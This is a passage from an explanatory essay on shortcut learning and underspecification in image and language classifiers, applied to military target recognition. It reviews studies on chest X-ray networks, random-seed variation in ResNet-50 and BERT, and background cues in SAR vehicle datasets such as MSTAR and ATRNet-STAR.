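and a network gains nothing by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues tested this remedy by assembling five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of the patients in each set had pneumonia, but the split between the hospitals varied.

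| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Balancing worked, in that the network did as well in Indiana as at the two original hospitals. The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the pattern is clear enough. The balanced network had the lowest score at the original hospitals and the highest in Indiana, so a team that chose its model by the ordinary test, held-out performance, would have chosen the one that did worst in Indiana.

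Designers who cannot collect balanced data can reweight what they have. They divide the examples into groups by label and cue, such as friendly tracks at the exercise height, friendly tracks at other heights, and the same for hostile ones. The training program gives each group equal weight in the loss, so a few friendly tankers at other heights count for as much as thousands at the usual one. If the collection contains no such tankers, reweighting cannot help and designers have to record some. The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of cues. Ten cues with two values each, combined with two labels, make 2,048 groups, or an average of about 24 tracks per group in a collection of 50,000.

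A third option is to vary the cue artificially. For example, if a vehicle's orientation in an image should make no difference, the program can rotate the training images at random.

All these methods require a person to identify the cue first. Balancing and reweighting also require the cue's value for every training example, and random rotation requires someone to decide that orientation is irrelevant. Zech and colleagues balanced their sets by hospital and sex but not by department, so a network could still have used the difference between scanners. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, a preference for simple rules can do harm merely because a model finds one group of examples harder than another.

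### Searching for shortcuts that nobody has named

According to *SPELUNKA* (2026), earlier methods for finding unknown shortcuts mainly looked for subsets of the data on which a model does badly at a defined classification task. An analyst might find that most of the misclassified friendly tracks come from one radar site, and then ask what is different there. This can uncover a cue that no one had listed, but only if the data include examples in which the cue gives the wrong answer. If every tanker in the collection flies at the same height, there are no such examples for height. *SPELUNKA* searches for unexpected associations in models that handle both images and text, and aims to give them meaningful names without a classification task. It also notes that any explanation produced after training may not account for an artefact that people cannot see or did not know about.

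Other researchers try to make models rely less on shortcuts without identifying them. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) trained a series of models, each on features that the earlier ones had not used, and combined them. The combined model handled random noise in the input much better. This method would give a safety analyst a more robust classifier, but she would still not know which shortcut to list in the "Cause" column of her failure analysis.

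It may also be possible to detect a shortcut from inside the network. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, measured how strongly the activity of each pair of units rose and fell together over many inputs, then looked for loops of units that tended to be active at the same time. They trained 70 networks on ordinary photographs and 70 on each of six doctored versions that contained planted shortcuts. On average, the loops in the doctored networks differed from those in the clean ones by far more than chance would explain. However, the method requires clean networks for comparison, and a team that does not know what is wrong with its data has none. Even when the method detects a problem, it does not identify the cue.

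One shortcut can hide another. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of different cues in pictures of birds, but its measure could not detect a shortcut that the network learned after another one. Shah and colleagues' networks began to use the complicated cues as soon as the simple one was gone. An engineer who removes the tankers' height from the data may therefore get a classifier that relies on their speed, so she would have to search for shortcuts again after each fix.

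### Large pretrained models

Much of this evidence comes from fairly small networks trained for one task. A newer approach starts with a large model already trained on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures. There is a reasonable argument that this should help, because few shortcuts work across such varied material. But Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that large data sets usually still contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

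Recent work mostly supports the sceptics. *MVI-Bench* (2025), which tests models on pairs of normal and misleading pictures, concludes that shortcut learning remains hard to reduce when training supplies the right answers without the reasons for them. But few of its pictures concern spurious cues, so it is not strong evidence on its own.

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models that classify a picture by finding the caption that fits it best. In the hardest test, the models had to tell city cars from country cars in composite pictures with two misleading cues, the background and an extra object such as a traffic light or a cow. The score was the accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations of car type, background and object. Larger models tended to do better on ordinary image recognition,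 where the rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.68. The correlation was 0.48 in a different test with one misleading cue, and 0.05, practically none, in the test with two.

The data made more difference. Models trained on more pictures tended to do better, even with two misleading cues. Those trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size, though the models also differed in other ways, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. This helps designers, who can control how they collect and filter data. None of the models had more than 3.6 billion weights, so the study does not show how the far larger models behind today's chatbots would do.

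Accuracy on the standard recognition test was a poor guide to which models would cope with misleading backgrounds and objects. Two models scored 83.1% and 83.0% on the standard test. With the misleading cues, the first got 86.4% right in its worst group and the second got 31.2%, which is worse than chance. Sarridis and colleagues could measure that difference only because the test's designers had already chosen those two cues to vary.

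## Why do equally accurate models behave differently in new conditions?

Public models with similar scores on a standard test can differ widely in how well they handle misleading backgrounds, but they usually differ in size and training data too. Differences in behavior are harder to explain when an engineer trains two models with the same program and data, changing only the random seed, and they are equally accurate on held-out data but behave differently in the field. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that this is common, and that it is a separate problem from a mismatch between the training data and the field.

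### The set of equally good models

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. Their formal definition starts from the model class, F, which contains every input-output rule that the architecture can produce with some setting of its weights. The risk of a model f is its average loss on examples from the training distribution P:

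R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is an input such as a radar track, Y is the right answer, ℓ is the loss, and E is the average over P. F* is the set of models in F whose risk is close to the lowest, and training returns one of them.

A held-out test estimates the risk, so it can show that a model belongs to F* but not which member it is. This matters only if the members would behave differently in the field, because the outcome then depends on choices that nobody made with the field in mind, such as the seed. Engineers need stress tests to see these differences. Each test probes one specific kind of off-distribution behaviour. It might use images from a new sensor, or change a feature of the input that should not affect the answer.

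### An example with two weights

Take an invented classifier for vehicles that computes a single score:

score = w₁ × shape + w₂ × background

Shape is +1 for the outline of an enemy vehicle and −1 for a friendly one. Background is +1 for woodland and −1 for open road. A positive score means "hostile". In the training pictures, every enemy vehicle happened to be in woodland and every friendly one on a road, so the two cues always agree. The model therefore gives the right score, +1 or −1, whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, and F* is the line of all such pairs (w₁, w₂). The pair (1, 0) uses only shape and the pair (0, 1) uses only background, but both are perfect on the training data and on any held-out pictures from the same collection.

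If the loss is the squared error, it equals (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² on every example. Its slope with respect to each weight is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1), so each training step adds the same amount to both. Training can therefore change the sum of the weights but never their difference. The two runs below use a step size of 0.25, which brings the loss to zero in one step.

| | Starting weights (w₁, w₂) | Final weights | Score for a friendly vehicle in woodland | Label |
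|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | Friendly |
| Run B | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 | −0.4 + 0.6 = +0.2 | Hostile |

The score in the last case is always w₂ − w₁, the random difference between the two weights before training. Testing on held-out pictures cannot reveal this difference, because none of them shows a friendly vehicle in woodland.

An engineer who had recorded the starting weights could predict both labels without running the training. She has no formula for doing this when a network has millions of weights and combines its inputs in nonlinear ways. Real training may also erase some of the starting point. Many teams use weight decay, which moves the weights slightly towards zero at every step. In the example, this would remove the difference between the weights. Every run would then give a friendly vehicle in woodland a score of zero, so the runs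 would agree but the score would be useless. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) examines how much of the starting point survives in image networks, and treats the answer as depending on the whole training procedure, not just the architecture.

Adding information to the training data works better. A single training picture of a friendly vehicle in woodland adds the condition w₁ − w₂ = 1, and the only pair that meets both conditions is (1, 0), the intended rule.

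D'Amour and colleagues give a similar example from epidemiology. In a standard model, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for D days. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that one number. Growth of 0.3 a day fits both β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.35 with D = 20. In the first case about 3% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 58%. When the researchers fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside evidence, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious.

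### Failures that every run shares

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. Suppose that camouflage makes the vehicle's shape misleading in one training picture in ten, while the background is always right. The only weights with zero loss are then (0, 1). Every run ends there whatever its starting point, and every copy of the classifier labels a friendly vehicle in woodland as hostile. The real example D'Amour and colleagues give is the surgical ink that misled the skin-lesion network. Doctors may have marked lesions using information that was not in the picture, in which case the most accurate model for those pictures would have to use the ink.

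This distinction matters for the "Cause" column. An engineer who knows the data well might foresee a structural failure, and if she misses it, she can find it by testing any of the trained models. With an underspecified failure, she may know that background and shape were never separated in the data and still not know which one the finished model uses. She can't find out by testing last year's version if the contractor has since retrained the model.

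### Fifty copies of an image classifier

To find out how often this happens, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. These copies differed only in their random seed. The researchers also made 30 copies of a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger collection, varying only the last stage of training. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs, on photographs with severe artificial damage, and on ObjectNet, a set of pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

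| Test | 50 ResNet-50 models, mean accuracy (standard deviation) | 30 larger pretrained models, mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

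The ResNet-50 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. The models that did better on the ordinary test did not reliably do better on damaged pictures, so nobody could have used held-out accuracy to pick the most robust one. Pretraining on more data raised accuracy on every test but did not remove the variation, and the spread was wider on pictures with altered contrast.

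Most of the loss of accuracy, however, was common to all the copies. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points, while the standard deviation across copies was only 2.4 points. An engineer who tested one copy would have learned that the other 49 can't handle pixelated pictures either.

But models with similar average accuracy can disagree on many individual pictures. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet, though their overall scores on ObjectNet were nearly the same. Some of these disagreements were between two wrong answers. For the larger networks, the figures were 6% and 25%. If a failure mode includes the conditions that trigger it, two copies with the same error rate can have different failure modes.

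D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a medical system designed for real use, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random start of their final training stage, and tested them on a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The copies' AUC scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of pictures from the new camera would not fully explain the difference. The researchers also compared two copies' predicted probabilities with how often patients actually had the disease. The two copies were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras but differed markedly on the new one. A similar experiment with skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between copies for some skin types, but the variation looked larger than chance for only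 one type, and the researchers describe that result as exploratory.

Simple linear models are affected too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear scores that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together in clusters, so each score could use a different variant from each cluster with almost no effect on its accuracy for British patients. The scores' accuracy varied far more for patients from other backgrounds, and its rank correlation with their accuracy for British patients was only 0.135.

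### A hundred copies of BERT

The widest variation in behavior comes from a language experiment. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) further trained BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did this 100 times, each time from the same pretrained weights. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer differed between runs. On the ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average.

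The stress test targeted an easy shortcut for this task, answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On sentence pairs like this, where guessing would score 50%, the worst copy scored 0% and the best 66.2%. The mean was 19%, so most copies relied heavily on the shortcut, but to very different degrees. Later work suggests that the copies had learned different rules. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that did well on this kind of sentence and those that failed occupy separate basins, which are regions of low loss separated by a ridge of higher loss. Gradual training does not easily move a model between them.

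All the copies in the same experiment shared some failures. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The student was stopped by the doctor", no copy scored more than 4% on the pairs where the second sentence did not follow from the first. All 100 copies also got the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary test examples wrong, though some of those examples probably had wrong labels. McCoy and colleagues would have found the problem with passives by testing any one copy, but for swapped subjects and objects, the result from one copy could have been anything from total failure to modest success.

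They held nearly all the starting weights constant, and suspected that repeating BERT's original training would produce still more variation. D'Amour and colleagues repeated that training five times, then ran 20 rounds of further training on each result. The new models rated how similar two sentences were, and the correlation between their ratings and people's ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. The correlation between each model's association of professions with men or women and US employment statistics ranged more widely, from 0.3 to 0.7. Models that were about equally good at the task therefore relied on a gender shortcut to quite different extents.

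### Larger language models

BERT is old and small by current standards. More recent evidence on language models is mixed, and somewhat more reassuring about ordinary behaviour than about unusual cases.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models by how much their predicted probabilities for the next word differed. During training, models with different seeds first became more alike, then diverged sharply. The larger ones then slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. The models agreed most on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the", and least on rare words and those that carry most of the content. If this holds more widely, bigger models will agree on common situations well before they agree on rare ones.

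Developers can spot some bad runs by watching the training curve. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained language models of five sizes with ten seeds each. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared nine of the seeds for the model with 410 million weights and found that two runs lay far from all the others. Both had shown sudden jumps in loss during training. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested how well models learned 34 grammatical patterns under 96 training conditions, with three seeds for each condition. The gap in learning score between the best and worst seed was usually small (the median was 0.020), but in a tenth of the cases it was at least eight times the median. The larger gaps tended to occur for patterns that were difficult for the models.

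Seeds also affect safety training. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained language models to refuse harmful requests and compared two seeds for each of several recipes. Between seeds, the rate of unsafe answers differed by at most 2.3 percentage points, but the rate of refusals of harmless requests differed by as much as 8. The choice of training data, which designers control, had a much larger effect than the seed. However, with only two seeds per recipe, the measured differences are only a lower limit on how much the results can vary.

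Some of the variation between runs may come from the particular examples in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) retrained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller version's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated spread in true accuracy on that kind of data was only 0.21 points, because runs did better or worse by chance on particular test examples. For the larger version the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all of the variation reflected differences in true accuracy. Models with equal true accuracy can still behave differently. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) tracked both individual answers and total scores in pretrained language models, and found significant variation in both.

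There is little evidence for the largest models, because nobody trains one many times just to compare the results. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out that even repeated fine-tuning is expensive enough to make such comparisons rare.

### Accuracy on the line

A large body of evidence seems to suggest that equally accurate models perform about equally well in new conditions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on held-out data with their accuracy under new conditions. Accuracy was usually lower under new conditions, but it was often predictable from held-out accuracy. When the two were plotted on suitably rescaled axes, the models lay close to a straight line across different architectures, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

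One of their data sets is close to military work. The models identified buildings and land use in satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013, and the researchers tested them on images from 2016 to 2018, scoring each model on its worst region of the world. Across 162 models, the line fitted to held-out accuracy accounted for 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on the later images (R² = 0.984). If such a line held for air-defence classifiers, an engineer who had tested a few models under the new conditions could forecast other models' accuracy there from their held-out accuracy alone.

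Miller and colleagues also offered a simple theory of the line. In it, each class of inputs is a round cloud of points, and the new conditions move the clouds' centres and change their spread. If α is the factor by which the original distance between the centres changes and γ is the factor by which the spread changes, then for a linear classifier in many dimensions

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy)

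where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With α/γ = 0.7, a held-out accuracy of 95% becomes about 87.5%, and 99% becomes about 95%. The formula assumes that the clouds also drift in some random direction that has nothing to do with the classifier.

The same paper reports exceptions. One set of models detected tumours in tissue slides and was tested on slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The linear fit was also poor for photographs with one kind of added noise, where R² was 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the researchers gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the photographs.

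### Why both findings can be true

The findings conflict partly because the studies compared different groups of models. Miller and colleagues included very good and very bad models, and a line explains most of the differences in a group like that. D'Amour and colleagues compared only models with the same held-out accuracy, for which the line predicts no difference. Suppose, ignoring the stretched axes, that accuracy under new conditions has a standard deviation of 15 points across a mixed group, and that R² is 0.98. The unexplained 2% of the variance still leaves a standard deviation of 15 × √0.02, or about 2.1 points, among models with equal held-out accuracy. That is close to the 2.4 points that separated the ResNet-50 copies on pixelated pictures.

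The size of the change in conditions also matters. Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, order the known patterns by the size of the shift. Under a mild shift, accuracy in the new conditions rises with held-out accuracy. Under a larger one, more of the cues that worked in training become unreliable, and models with equal held-out accuracy vary in their accuracy in the new conditions. With a still larger shift, the relationship can reverse, so that the models with the best held-out accuracy do worse in the new conditions. In the extreme case, nothing the models have learned is useful. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that this ordering is informal and that nobody can know in advance where a given task falls on it.

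They found reversals in real data, including the tissue slides. They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retrained the last layer of each for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, versions with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. They argue that earlier studies missed this because those studies pooled different networks and trained each for a fixed time. They also found reversals in four of five further data sets. As with the pneumonia networks, choosing the version with the best held-out score could mean choosing one that does worse in new conditions.

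Mislabelled training data can have the same effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the relation reversed when the data contained both wrong labels and misleading cues, and the models trained long enough to fit even the wrong labels. When training stopped earlier, the usual relation held. Engineers can act on this by checking labels and stopping training early.

She may also be able to use unlabeled recordings to check whether the line holds. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree does too, with nearly the same slope. On two data sets where accuracy did not follow a line, agreement did not either. But the recordings must come from the new conditions, and before a war they may not exist.

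Even when models with higher accuracy on held-out data are also more accurate on new data overall, the relation can reverse for a large part of the new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from a hospital system they had not seen. Across all these images, accuracy on held-out data and accuracy on the new images had a correlation of 0.86. But when the researchers searched for a subset where the relation reversed, they found 55,000 images for which the correlation was −0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the chest lining or an enlarged central chest cavity.

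A search for a bad subset might find one by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose each subset using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the hardest images showed almost none. The largest subset with a reversed correlation ranged from 6% of the new data for one set of drawings and photographs to about three-quarters for the X-rays. Team member Marzyeh Ghassemi told MIT EECS, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of new data. That is possible, but a negative correlation shows only that better models tended to do worse on those subsets.

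An air-defence classifier could have the same problem. A new version might be more accurate overall in a new theatre but more likely than the old one to mislabel friendly helicopters. An engineer could find this by breaking down the results by type of aircraft, if type is what matters. But Salaudeen and colleagues often could not say what the images in a reversed subset had in common. They asked other AI models to describe the difference and got inconsistent answers, and they suspect that some of the relevant cues are invisible to people.

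The lines may also look more dependable than they are because of how researchers choose their tests. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives the conditions under which a change of data reveals that a model relies on a misleading cue, and shows that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading data sets still show the line, so the paper concludes that they do not really test for misleading cues. A classifier that relies on such a cue can therefore pass several off-distribution tests in which the cue happens to keep working.

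In war, an opponent also chooses some of the conditions. The theory of Miller and colleagues requires the change in conditions to be independent of the models, and they note that the linear relationship between accuracy in old and new conditions can break down badly if an adversary who knows the models picks the change. D'Amour and colleagues analysed such a case mathematically, using simple networks with random first layers and indistinguishable error on held-out data. For any one network, they could find a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled its error but barely affected the others. The harmful direction depended on the random numbers drawn for that network. A classifier's designers therefore could not have found such a shift in the training plan, but an enemy who captured a working classifier could search for one by experiment.

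## What has been observed in military systems?

Armed forces rarely publish tests of their own recognition systems, so the best controlled evidence on military targets comes from researchers who work with public radar images of vehicles. None of their networks is a fielded weapon, but armed forces need systems that can recognize vehicles in such images, and anyone can repeat the experiments.

### Ten vehicles on flat grass

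The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An aircraft sends out radar pulses as it flies past the target, and a computer combines the echoes into a picture. This works at night and through cloud, but the picture shows only how strongly each spot on the ground reflects the pulses. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the beam could not reach. The grass or soil around it makes a speckled pattern that radar engineers call clutter.

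Much of the research uses MSTAR, a dataset that the US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the 1990s. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of studies on recognising targets in SAR images still rely on it. MSTAR covers ten types of vehicle, including the Soviet T-72 tank. In the standard test, researchers train a network on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointing 17° below the horizontal and test it on 3,203 images taken at 15°. Good networks now classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

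All the vehicles stood on flat grassland, and Liu and colleagues note that most of the public images come from the same location. An engineer who read that in a data plan might well conclude that the background could not help a network, since it was the same for every vehicle. In fact it differs slightly from one type to the next. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured the difference with the signal-to-clutter ratio:

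SCR = 20 × log₁₀(average brightness of the vehicle / average brightness of the clutter)

In the MSTAR radar images, the typical ratio of a vehicle's brightness to that of the ground around it varies between vehicle types, but for any one type it is much the same in the training and test images. A network can therefore narrow down the type of vehicle from how the surrounding grass looks. Li and colleagues mention that the height, density and water content of vegetation change how grass reflects radar. Nobody outside the programme can check which of these matters here, because details of how the images were collected are not public.

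### Twenty years of warnings

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, credits Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) with discovering that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using clutter that the training and test images shared. They also warned against assuming that the scores would hold in real conditions. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it identified more than 40% of the vehicles correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

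Belloni and colleagues (2021) tested a trained network that was 98% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 27% when they masked the vehicle, and to 33% when they removed the clutter and left the vehicle in place. Some of each drop may have occurred because the network had not been trained on images with parts missing. Geng and colleagues avoided most of that problem by replacing the clutter with other clutter, and accuracy still fell to between 50% and 60%.

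Li and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how much the vehicle, shadow and clutter in a picture each contributed to a network's decision. Because the parts affect each other, the amount each one adds depends on which others are already present. The Shapley value is the average amount a part adds over every possible order of adding the parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network's score for the right answer is 0 with no parts present, 4 with only the vehicle, 2 with only the clutter and 10 with both. The clutter adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 4. By the same reasoning, the vehicle's is 6.

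Across eight networks, clutter contributed between 27% and 50% of the classification decision. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, relied on clutter the most, with half of its decision coming from the clutter and only 27% from the vehicle. Another network scored 97.2%, with 27% of its decision coming from the clutter and 53% from the vehicle. A buyer who saw only the accuracy figures would have had no reason to prefer the second network. For the four vehicle types with the lowest signal-to-clutter ratios, one of the networks had lower confidence in the correct answer when the vehicle was visible.

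The same paper tested the explanation by randomly varying the clutter's brightness, so that the ratio no longer matched the type of vehicle. Clutter then contributed less, which confirms that brightness was part of the cue. But networks with many weights still used the clutter's texture, so removing one shortcut again left a second one in place.

### What is left when the vehicle is gone

By 2026 the weakness of MSTAR was old news. Shaya asked whether newer data and newer networks had cured it.

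Liu and colleagues, from China's National University of Defense Technology, spent nearly two years collecting the newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, seen from four angles. They report 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, and uses 97,375.

Shaya's main network was ConvNeXt, a standard image network that had already been trained on photographs. Shaya trained it separately on whole images, on images with a square around the vehicle blanked out, and on images with everything except that square blanked out. Each trained network was tested on the same kind of image it was trained on, whereas in Belloni's experiment the masking was new at test time. Each number below is an average over three random seeds.

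| Test images | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, held-out images from the training scenes | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% |

On MSTAR, a network that saw only a 16-pixel-wide frame of grass around the edge of each image, and never the vehicle itself, identified the vehicle correctly in nearly three cases out of four. On ATRNet-STAR's random split it was right 63.3% of the time, where guessing would give 2.5%. The blanked square that hides the vehicle moves with it, so the square's position might have revealed which vehicle it was. Shaya therefore trained another network on the position alone, and it scored 5.2%, so position explains very little of the 63.3%. The random split may explain more, because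 images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, as Shaya notes, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

These two rows show that the background contains enough information to identify the vehicle. They don't show that a network uses the background when the vehicle is visible, and the vehicle alone was enough for a high score. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) found in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* that two networks did clearly better on MSTAR when they were given less of the background, which does not quite agree with Shaya's figures.

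Changing the scene is the stronger test. Shaya trained networks on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested them on images of vehicles among factories, on city streets and in woodland. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. Networks given only the square around the vehicle scored 30.8%, eight points higher, so the background in the new scenes was misleading the networks whose input included it. The gain appeared in all three kinds of scene.

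But those eight points are a small part of the 74-point loss. Networks that saw only the vehicle also did badly in the new scenes, falling from 94.7% to 30.8%. Part of the reason may be that the typical vehicle filled only about 45 by 45 pixels of the 80-by-80 square, so about two-thirds of a "vehicle only" picture was still ground. A vehicle's radar image also changes with its surroundings. Li and colleagues warn that a vehicle's radar signature is unstable when the imaging conditions change, so a network that had learned to ignore the grass entirely could still fail.

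### A model trained on radar from the start

A network trained on radar images instead of photographs might rely more on the vehicle. Shaya tested this with SARATR-X, a foundation model, which is a large network that learns general patterns before learning a particular task. Its developers trained it on about 180,000 radar images by hiding parts of each image and having the network fill them in.

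SARATR-X relied on the background more than ConvNeXt did. With the vehicle blanked out, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR's random split, four to six points above ConvNeXt, and it scored higher with every seed. The two networks scored almost the same on whole images, so the usual test would not have revealed the difference. In new scenes SARATR-X scored 16.8%, below ConvNeXt's 22.8%, but this ranking means little because the dataset's own published results rank them in the opposite order.

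Shaya suspects that learning to fill in hidden patches of images teaches a network a lot about terrain texture, which helps it identify vehicles within one collection but causes errors in the next. Nobody has tested that explanation, and Shaya tried only one foundation model, trained in one way.

### Three seeds that agree

In the new scenes, the standard deviation of ConvNeXt's accuracy between seeds was 0.8 points, both with whole images and with the vehicle alone. This is small compared with the 74-point fall in accuracy, so the failure is mostly structural. An engineer who tested one copy in a new scene would know roughly how badly the others would do.

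She would know less about which vehicles the other copies would confuse, because copies with similar averages can still disagree on many individual pictures, as the ResNet-50 copies did.

### Looking from a new angle

Radar images change a lot with the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down. Shaya measured the effect by training networks at some of the four angles in ATRNet-STAR (15°, 30°, 45° and 60°) and testing them at the others. Each network had 230 images of each type, regardless of how many angles they came from.

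Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% at a gap of 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°, while networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on held-out images from that angle. Training at more angles did not improve accuracy, at least with this little data. At a gap of 15°, networks trained at one, two and three angles averaged 57.9%, 57.5% and 56.3%. The gap alone would still be only a rough guide to accuracy, since results at 15° ranged from 37% to 73%, and the worst were all at 60°, the steepest view.

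Real collections are patchier than this, with some types recorded from every angle and others from only one. Shaya imitated that by training networks on 40 types seen at 15°, 30 of which were also seen at 60°, and then testing them at 60°. Accuracy on the other ten types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had been seen at 60° in training. The networks labeled 89.5% of images of these ten types as one of the other 30. Apparently they had learned to classify anything seen from 60° as one of the types they had already seen from that angle.

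In a war, the gaps in the training pictures would probably not be random, because an army can photograph its own vehicles from any angle but has to use whatever pictures of the enemy's it can get. A network trained on those pictures would tend to classify enemy vehicles as friendly when they appeared at an unusual angle. If the gaps were in the pictures of an ally's equipment, it might classify the ally as hostile.

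Unlike the background cue, this failure is predictable from an engineer's data plan. The plan lists which types the team recorded from which angles, and Shaya's experiment established the general pattern, so before any training she can write in the "Cause" column that the network will probably misname a certain truck viewed from 60°. Shaya also draws a practical rule from this pattern. Because the viewing angle is always available to the system, it can pass the picture to a human analyst whenever the nearest training image of a candidate type was taken from too different an angle.

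There are good reasons not to apply Shaya's numbers to a battlefield. The vehicles in the newer dataset are cars, buses, vans and lorries, and tanks may be easier or harder to tell apart. The networks used only the strength of the echoes, not the phase and polarisation that a military radar can also record. Nearly all the results come from one architecture with three seeds, and one researcher did the work, although the code is public. The military may also have far better data than any university. The direction of the background effect is much less doubtful, since several groups have found an effect in the same direction in MSTAR over two decades.

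### Three stories from real programmes

Reports from inside military programmes are closer to real use but much less controlled. The best-known ones all describe systems that are old by the standards of this technology.

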